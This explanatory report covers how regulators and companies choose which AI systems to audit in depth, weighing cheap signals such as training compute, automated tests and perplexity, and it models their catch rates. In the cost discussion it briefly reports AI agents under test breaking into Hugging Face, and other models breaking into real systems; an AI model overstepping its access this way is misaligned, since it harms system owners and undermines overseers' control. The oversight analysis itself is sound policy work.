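# Choosing which AI systems to review in depth: what cheap risk signals are worth, and what happens when they are gamed

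## What is targeted review, and why not review every AI system in depth?

Targeted review means choosing which AI systems to examine closely when there are too few examiners for all of them. A company, government institute or regulator gathers a cheap piece of information about every system, then sends experts to the systems that look riskiest. Tax offices and workplace inspectorates have long chosen their cases in a similar way. The method's usefulness depends on how well the cheap information tracks the real risk, and on whether the people under review can change that information without changing the risk.

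Targeted review has two stages. The first gives every system a screening signal, meaning any cheap indicator of risk that can be collected for many systems, such as the computing power used in training or a score on an automated test. Whoever runs the scheme then either ranks the systems and works down the list until the reviewers' time runs out, or sets a cut-off and reviews everything above it. A ranking keeps the workload fixed, whereas a regulator who sets a cut-off can end up with sixty systems above it and staff to review only twenty. The second stage is the intensive review, a costly expert examination of one AI system. The review reduces risk only if the developer then repairs the fault, delays the release or withdraws a feature, either by choice or because a regulator orders it to.

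Several groups already recommend some form of targeted review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audit plans that follow an organisation's risk profile instead of rotating through its departments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says the right mix of outside assessment depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous capability threshold and where its developer deploys it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) advises government AI safety institutes to "prioritize critical audits", meaning direct work on systems where the risks, the uncertainty and the cost of checking a developer's claims are all high. The paper bases this advice on case studies of nine auditing regimes in other high-risk industries, but it does not measure how effective those regimes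 were.

### What an intensive review involves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description, sorting reviews of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) into four levels of assurance.

At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks on one system. The team sends inputs to several versions of the system through a programming interface, reads the reasoning the model writes out before answering, and can switch off the filters that normally block harmful requests. It runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or biology, and does limited red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the system to see how it fails. It also reads the developer's documents and interviews a few key staff.

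The next level takes months. Reviewers get partial access to the system's internals, samples of its logs, and records of how the company allocated computing power and made safety decisions. They repeat a sample of the company's tests to check whether staff ran them as described, and they interview people across departments about what happens in practice. The two highest levels involve years of oversight with full access, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither was yet feasible.

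A review lasting a few weeks can find dangerous capabilities that standard testing reveals, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. It can't find capabilities that take unusual skill to draw out, or anything the company hides. A review lasting months can also catch negligence and cherry-picked test results, but it would still miss a sophisticated fraud.

### What it costs, and what is scarce

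Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that the cheapest kind of review costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that a multi-month review costs $1 million or more. Continuous oversight could cost several million dollars a year.

One recent case suggests that these figures are not inflated. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and worked from some 1,300 transcripts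 and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was far more than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The computing bill alone, before salaries, fell within the range that Brundage and colleagues give for a whole review of several weeks. An incident with hundreds of agents is an extreme case, and an ordinary review needn't cost as much per day.

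Test materials can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client wanted a hacking test built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000.

Still, a shortage of qualified people probably limits in-depth review more than money does. At the lower estimate, reviewing 200 systems would cost $60 million to $120 million, which the AI industry could afford. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the leading companies as turning to a "handful of small third-party groups", most of them nonprofits. METR is among the best known. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026, including nine from 2025 and two from 2026. In 2026 METR also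 carried out two broader exercises on risk inside AI companies.

Governments would have to build up their own staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing, though they call their figures rough first approximations. The shortage is worst for the work that examines dangerous capabilities most directly. Gomez and colleagues point out that testing a model takes AI safety specialists, who are scarce, while conventional auditors can do most of the work of checking a company's access controls or decision procedures. Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers as the obvious people to draw on. They warn that auditors who fear lawsuits may turn down the riskiest systems, where outside review is most valuable. The job also lacks settled standards. California's governor signed laws on standards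 for verification organisations and on a registry of evaluators only in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Reviewers also have limited time. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, and that they share one access point with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, so reviewers have to use part of their capacity to re-examine systems.

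Reviewers also need access, which the developer controls. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a second version that OpenAI called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" with deeper access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards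 for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Some people would review every company instead of choosing among them. In an open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask all frontier AI companies to take in independent evaluators. This is realistic because there are few frontier companies. But each company has many models, and customers put each model to many uses, so the evaluators inside still have to decide where to look. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which all frontier AI gets at least the lowest level of review and the most advanced developers get the second level. Reviewers would still have to choose which systems to examine in more depth.

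### Developers, models and deployments

A signal can be about a developer, a model or a deployment, which here means one model in one use. Examples are a company's record of publishing safety information (developer), the amount of compute used in training (model), and the permissions a bank gives an AI agent on its payment system (deployment).

Confusing information about developers, models and deployments leads to bad choices. Suppose ten developers have 20 systems each, and two of each developer's systems have a serious problem. Even perfect information about the developers is then useless for picking systems, because all ten look alike. Information about models has a similar limitation. A homework tutor and a bank's payment agent may run on the same model and so get the same score. Brundage and colleagues observe that small changes, such as switching on a new tool or loosening a filter,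 can materially alter what a system will do even when the model stays the same. Information about deployments would distinguish such cases, but there are far more deployments than models, and they change all the time.

The intensive review also has to fit the risk. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. METR has also moved toward assessing more than the model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR staff assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, with access to each company's most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report*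 (2026) calls periodic assessment of a company much more promising than assessment of a single model at release for addressing risks from AI systems that pursue unintended goals. This matters for screening too, because a list of released products leaves out systems that a company runs only in-house, and those systems get no risk signal.

### The basic terms and a worked example

Imagine a regulator with 200 AI systems on its list. Twenty of them have a serious problem: a fault or dangerous capability that an intensive review would find and that would justify action. The regulator doesn't know which twenty, and it has the staff for 20 reviews. The numbers are invented and deliberately round, since nobody knows the true share for AI systems. The following terms describe the situation:

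- Base rate: the share of all systems that have a serious problem. Here it is 20 out of 200, or 10%.
- Capacity: the share of all systems that the regulator can review in depth, here also 10%.
- Catch rate: the share of the systems with a serious problem that end up under review.
- False alarm: a review that goes to a system without a serious problem.
- Miss: a system with a serious problem that nobody reviews.

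If the regulator picks its 20 systems at random, each has a 10% chance of having a problem, so it finds 20 × 0.10 = 2 problem systems on average. With a perfect signal, it would find all 20.

| | By lot (average) | Perfect signal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problem, reviewed | 2 | 20 |
| No serious problem, reviewed (false alarm) | 18 | 0 |
| Serious problem, not reviewed (miss) | 18 | 0 |
| No serious problem, not reviewed | 162 | 180 |
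| Catch rate | 10% | 100% |

Under a lottery, the average catch rate equals the capacity, whatever the base rate. False alarms and misses match in both columns because the example has as many reviews as problems, so each review of a sound system leaves one faulty system unexamined. The 2 is an average, and about one lottery in nine would find no problems.

Twenty reviews at $300,000 to $600,000 each cost the regulator $6 million to $12 million, whether it chooses systems by lottery or with a perfect signal. By lottery it finds 2 problems, at $3 million to $6 million each, and with a perfect signal it finds 20, at a tenth of that cost per problem. With any real signal it finds between 2 and 20, or fewer than 2 if gaming (changing the signal without changing the risk) makes the dangerous systems look like the safe ones.

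The example treats all serious problems as equally bad and assumes that a review never misses one. Real reviews do miss some, because a few weeks of testing can't catch everything. If reviewers found only 80% of the problems in the systems they reviewed, choosing systems by lottery would uncover 1.6 problems on average and choosing them with the perfect signal would uncover 16, so the ratio would still be ten to one.

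### Finding problems and deterring them

Counting problems found makes sense if the purpose of review is to find them. Review can also deter, because a developer that expects one may test more carefully beforehand or drop a risky feature. The two purposes can call for different rules. A regulator that wants to find as many problems as possible reviews the systems that the signal rates as riskiest, but deterrence requires giving every developer some chance of review, including those whose systems look safe, because a developer that knows it won't be reviewed can cut corners without fear of a reviewer finding out.

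Deterrence also requires reviewers who can insist on access, and reviewers of frontier AI currently mostly can't. Companies give access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". In its exercise with the four companies, METR let each participant withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information.

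One review rule can lead to fewer finds than another and still leave fewer problems undiscovered. Suppose there are 20 problems. Under the first rule, nobody changes their behaviour and reviewers find 12, so 8 remain. Under the second, developers are worried enough to fix 5 on their own, and reviewers then find 9 of the other 15, so 6 remain.

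## Which cheap signals are used for AI systems, and how well do they predict?

Companies and regulators apply cheap, plausible signals to AI systems, but nobody seems to have measured where most of these signals fall between the lottery and the perfect signal in the worked example. The evidence on how well they predict is mostly indirect.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act uses it as a first filter. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this category.

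A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires companies that sign to complete a full risk assessment, at a minimum before they put the model on the market. The developer does most of this work itself, so the threshold doesn't guarantee an intensive review by outsiders.

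Lawmakers had good reason to choose compute. A developer can estimate it at almost no cost from the number of chips and the length of the training run, before anyone has tested the model. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT.

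Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Developers train models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, then made post-training far more productive, so a model could improve with less total compute.

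Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training performs equally well, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The saving is a rough estimate and varies with the benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). A compute threshold anywhere between those two budgets would flag the first model and miss the second, even though they are equally capable.

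GPT-5 wasn't an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

The EU threshold may also catch too many models. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. A threshold that so many models pass can catch every dangerous system and still give a regulator little help in choosing which ones to review. Suppose 100 of the regulator's 200 systems exceed the threshold, including all 20 with a serious problem. If the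 regulator uses its 20 reviews on systems picked at random from those 100, it finds 4 problems on average, compared with 2 if it picks from all 200. The chairs suggested raising the threshold, letting developers contest the presumption quickly, or adding measures of capability.

Which compute to count is also somewhat unclear. Developers sometimes use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller model's total. The usual figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

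Epoch AI expected compute to become more informative again. Post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the total budget, and further progress would then require bigger training runs. If so, GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Even then, compute will be more useful for identifying models near the frontier than for identifying which of those models has a serious problem.

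### Automated tests that trigger deeper ones

Compute measures what goes into a model, so developers also test what it can do. In an automated test, a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks and a program marks the answers. Once a test exists, developers can rerun it on every new version for little more than the cost of running the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Under most of these policies, the company describes a level of dangerous capability and uses test results to judge whether a model has reached it.

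OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" alongside expert-led "deep dives". *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published in April 2025, explains that testing has to keep pace because the company now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the scalable evaluations as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can ask for more evaluation.

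Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still appears to be the latest published text in December 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes two safety reviews added in the meantime, one that a model must pass to move from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers.

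In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Free Press Journal reported later that month that OpenAI was holding back a significant number of Astra-related and cyber-related projects until they met a tougher security standard. Short tests can therefore help lead a company to delay projects, but one alarm can't establish how accurate the tests are, because accuracy also depends on how many dangerous models pass them without an alarm.

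For hacking, at least, companies can compare test scores with real-world results. In November OpenAI gave a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classified as high severity. Findings like these come from skilled people working with the model, so they resemble an intensive review more than a quick test. Comparing them with the same model's automated scores would be a real check on those scores.

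Companies that sign the EU code accept a similar two-stage arrangement. Throughout a model's life, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which are exempt from the code's detailed requirements for full evaluations. If the results are concerning, the company broadens or deepens its assessment, or repeats the full assessment. Each company defines the trigger points for the lighter evaluations, for example by time, training compute, stage of development or user access. The code doesn't set numbers for these trigger points, but the company has to describe and justify them in a document that the EU's AI Office can read. CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the code, and that Meta had said it wouldn't sign.

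The clearest set of triggers is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose version 3.1 dates from April. The company carries out what it calls a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, though it may skip this for low-risk releases such as one to a few trusted testers. The cheap signals come into play for later versions of the model:

- After a round of post-training, staff look at the new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks.
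- If these suggest a material gain in capability, staff ask whether the gain could undermine the company's earlier reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable. They may run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests to find out.
- If the answer is yes, the company does another full assessment.

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" to detect when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model hits one, staff work out how close it is to that level and bring in outside experts as needed. If staff decide that the model is still far from it, they may raise the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alarm was false, but the company's own staff decide whether it was, and the policy gives no numbers that outsiders could use to check their judgment. Model size is also one of the inputs, though GPT-5 is a reason not to rely on it much.

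Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 tied safeguards to capability thresholds and required follow-up assessments in some cases. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, July) still has thresholds, but describes them in words. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed such a threshold. It relies on published risk reports, which it aims to submit to outside reviewers.

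This flexibility has a good rationale, since a test Anthropic chose in 2025 could be far too easy for a model built in 2026. But nobody can calculate the error rate of a trigger the company hasn't fixed in advance. If a model later turns out to be dangerous, outsiders won't know whether the test failed or staff disregarded its result.

### General capability scores

Most tests in company policies look for particular dangers, while a general capability index rates each model's overall ability with one number. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare two models that weren't tested on all the same benchmarks. A regulator pays almost nothing to use it because others have already paid for the testing.

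An index of this kind could help reviewers decide which models to examine first, and Google DeepMind already uses general benchmark scores this way when it checks new versions. But the index can't distinguish between two products built on the same model, and it contains no information about safeguards. Reviewing a highly capable model with strong safeguards may be less useful than reviewing a slightly less capable one with none.

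In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different general score. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

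log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower value means better prediction. The third column of the table converts OpenAI's values into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
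|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| a later model, not named | about 0.76 | 47% | new results on open problems in mathematics |

Pachocki wants the industry to agree on limits based partly on this score. Developers would commit not to go past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published later that month, repeats the proposal and adds that perplexity should be used alongside other evaluations. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date.

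Perplexity has a clear advantage over benchmarks, which can't distinguish models once the models get nearly everything right, as they eventually do. Developers have used perplexity to measure progress since the early GPT models. Its main weakness, which training compute shares, is that it leaves out most of what happens after pre-training. Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same score, although nearly three years separate them.

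Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because developers train on different data, split text into tokens differently and test on different material. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code that outsiders can't use to check them. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief has objected that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable.

A deeper problem is that the score doesn't indicate which capabilities to expect. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. So a low score may be a good reason to review a model in depth, but reviewers can't use it to decide whether to look for skill in hacking, biology or something else.

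### Incident reports, disclosures and expert alerts

Incident reports record what has already gone wrong, so they are harder to dismiss than test scores but often come too late. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a serious incident can lead a company to assess a model in more depth. The code also lists near misses, including those involving similar models, among the possible grounds for reassessing the company's whole safety framework. It states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, presumably to make companies more willing to report. It also calls for companies to keep records before anything happens, because the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time staff notice an incident.

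The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led directly to an intensive review, METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI. The incident may also have been informative about other companies. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic followed OpenAI's disclosure by reporting signs that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. Until then, a regulator relying on incident reports would have found none for Anthropic. A reported incident is therefore a strong reason to look closely, but the lack of one is weak evidence of safety.

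Voluntary disclosures have a similar weakness. A regulator could easily check whether a company has reported on its testing and treat silence as a warning sign, but silence is too common to narrow the choice much. CSET cites an assessment in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The EU code won't necessarily change this, because companies have to publish summaries of their safety reports only under limited conditions, although the AI Office sees more than the public does.

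Article 90 of the AI Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an intensive review under Article 92, which lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through appointed experts. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

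An alert combines many pieces of information with expert judgement, so it could well predict better than any single number. But it will also depend on what the panel happens to hear about. The chairs of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which would give the regulator information that companies don't volunteer. They also wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, since following up on warnings takes staff.

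### How people use a system, and who makes it

Some signals describe the deployment instead of the model: the field of use, the tools the system can reach, the number of users and the complaints they make. The company that runs the product already has most of this information, so collecting it takes little effort. A regulator has to ask for it, and ask again whenever the product changes.

Field of use and access to tools are the most plausible of these signals, because they help determine what harm a fault could do. Anthropic has a threshold of this kind for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. The company expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they might influence how developers train and test the next models. The EU code mentions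 user access and "affordances" (roughly, what a system is in a position to do) as possible triggers for lighter-touch tests. The AI Act will put stricter duties on AI in fields such as hiring and credit scoring.

The number of users measures how many people a fault could affect. The AI Act lists it among the criteria the Commission can use to place a model in the systemic-risk category even if its training compute is below the threshold. Using it makes sense if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible. But the worked example treats all serious problems as equally bad, so user numbers would raise the catch rate there only if popular systems were also more likely to be faulty, which nobody has shown.

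A regulator who counts complaints has to allow for the number of users. Ranking by the raw count would put a product with 1,000 complaints and 10 million users above one with 100 complaints and 10,000 users, although users of the second complain a hundred times as often. Complaints also reveal only the faults that users notice and dislike, and someone who gets help with a weapon from a chatbot has no reason to complain.

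Company size is the easiest signal to check, since a regulator can read a company's revenue in its accounts. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Illinois's SB 315 also uses company size. The EU code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

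These rules have a fair purpose, because a review that barely affects a large company could ruin a small one. But a company's size is a better indicator of whether it can afford a review than of how risky its systems are. Size and risk have been correlated mainly because only rich companies could afford to train the most capable models. If new methods can cut the cost of a given capability tenfold, as in Epoch AI's example, smaller companies will be able to build systems that only large ones can build now.

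### Comparing a cheap test with a costly one

Testing how well any of these signals predicts requires reviewing both systems that it flags and systems that it doesn't, then comparing the results. No such comparison appears to have been published for training compute, capability indices, perplexity, disclosures, incident reports, qualified alerts, deployment signals or company size. The automated tests in company policies don't seem to have a published catch rate either. The EU rules won't produce this comparison by themselves, because they require full assessments mainly for models above the compute threshold, which leaves few results for models below it.

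The nearest thing to a check comes from biology. By mid-2025 the leading models were outperforming human experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. These scores made researchers and policymakers worry that AI might help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models gave beginners that kind of help in a laboratory.

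The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had picked these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the models ran without the safety filters that normally screen requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

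The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. Before the trial, biology experts and experienced forecasters had overestimated both rates, predicting 27% with AI and 12% without.

The models may have helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish them. In an unplanned analysis pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the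 chance of success, to 2.62.

Several things may explain the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions and know which details to include, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Some of the work depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who exchanged more text with the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

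The benchmark scores may still indicate a real risk, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed an effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users, better tools or newer models could make a larger difference. The trial does show that a model can beat experts on a written test without giving beginners a large advantage in the laboratory.

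To screen models, a regulator needs a benchmark that ranks the more dangerous ones above the less dangerous ones, even if it doesn't predict exactly how much help each model gives. The trial can't show whether the benchmark ranks models correctly, because everyone in the AI group had access to high-scoring models and nobody was assigned a low-scoring one. If the low-scoring models had helped even less, the benchmark would still be a useful way to choose which models to review, however badly it exaggerates the danger.

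The trial also shows why such checks are rare. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 laboratory hours in total. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks, and the results came out six months after the last session.

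## How much does a weak signal improve the choice?

A regulator without measured catch rates can use a simple model to calculate the catch rate for any assumed signal strength. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) builds such a model for public agencies that have to find the people in greatest need but have too few caseworkers to look at everyone. In an AIhub interview of the same title (2025), the lead author also mentions fraud investigators choosing which cases to pursue, which is closer to the problem of reviewing AI systems. In the worked example of 200 systems, the model implies that even a weak signal would roughly double the number of problems found.

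### The screening model

Every system has a true risk, which only an intensive review could reveal, and a signal, which the regulator can see. The model assumes that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that a single number, the correlation r, describes how closely they are related. The signal contains no information about risk when r = 0 and ranks the systems perfectly by risk when r = 1.

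The regulator ranks all systems by the signal and reviews the top share a, which is the capacity. It hopes to find the share b with the highest true risk, which is the base rate. The catch rate is the probability that a system belongs to both groups, divided by b:

catch rate = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(a), Φ⁻¹(b); r) / b

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a cut-off on the bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation r both fall beyond their cut-offs. The paper is about finding the lowest values, such as the lowest incomes, but the formula works equally well for the highest risks because the bell curve is symmetrical.

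In the worked example, a and b are both 10%, so each cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If the signal is useless, the chance that a system passes both cut-offs is 10% × 10% = 1%, or 2 systems out of 200, as in the lottery. With r = 0.3, the chance rises to 2.16%, or 4.3 systems. Dividing 2.16% by the base rate of 10% gives a catch rate of 21.6%.

The table repeats this calculation for other correlations. Its figures come from applying the formula to the invented example, not from the paper or from measurements of AI systems. The second column gives the chance that the signal ranks the riskier of two randomly picked systems higher. The last column gives the number of reviews needed to find as many problems, on average, if systems were chosen by lottery instead of by the signal.

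| Correlation r | Riskier of two systems ranked higher | Catch rate | Problems found in 20 reviews | Random reviews needed to find as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 17% | 3.4 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 22% | 4.3 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 32% | 6.5 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 47% | 9.4 | 94 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 20 | 200 |

A signal with r = 0.3 is only slightly better than a coin toss at telling which of two systems is riskier. Yet a regulator that uses it to choose 20 systems to review finds as many problems as one that reviews 43 chosen at random. The signal helps more here because the regulator reviews only the top-ranked systems, where small advantages add up.

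The compute threshold in the earlier example led to 4 finds on average, as would a ranking with a correlation of about 0.27.

These are averages, and with only 20 reviews, luck matters. At r = 0.3 the regulator would still find two or fewer problems in roughly one round out of seven, so it couldn't judge a weak signal by a single year's results.

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, used the same normal model to calculate how much a company gains by hiring on test scores. Their tables give the same catch rates for this example, rounded to whole percentages. They objected to a common formula that rated a test with a correlation of 0.5 as only 13% as good as a perfect one, and a test with a correlation of 0.2 as only 2% as good. Suppose half of all employees are satisfactory and a company hires the best-scoring 30%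 of applicants on a test with a correlation of 0.5. Then 74% of those hired will be satisfactory, or 84% if the company hires only the best-scoring 10%.

In the worked example, a signal with r = 0.2 gives 8% of the improvement a perfect signal would bring, and one with r = 0.5 gives 25%. Both percentages are higher than the old formula suggested, but a weak signal still misses most of the faulty systems. At r = 0.3, an average of 15.7 of the 20 go unreviewed.

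### Why the first bit of information counts

For a very weak signal, the catch rate rises in proportion to r:

catch rate ≈ a + r × φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) × φ(Φ⁻¹(b)) / b

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. In the worked example both heights are about 0.1755, so the catch rate is roughly 0.10 + 0.31r.

Statisticians often describe a signal instead by its explained variance, R², the share of the variation in risk that the signal accounts for. In this model R² equals r², so a gain proportional to r is proportional to the square root of R². A square root curve is vertical at zero, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the catch rate's slope with respect to R² grows without limit as R² approaches zero.

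In the example, the first percentage point of explained variance adds about 0.67 finds to the 2 finds from the lottery. The next point adds only 0.31. Once the signal explains 25% of the variance, another point adds about 0.12.

The gain rises steeply at first partly because it is measured against the share of variance explained rather than the correlation, r. Explaining even 1% of the variance requires a correlation of 0.1, which a regulator may have to work to get. Measured against r, the gain starts as nearly a straight line, and each step of 0.1 adds somewhat more than the one before. A regulator therefore shouldn't dismiss a signal because it explains only a few percent of the variance.

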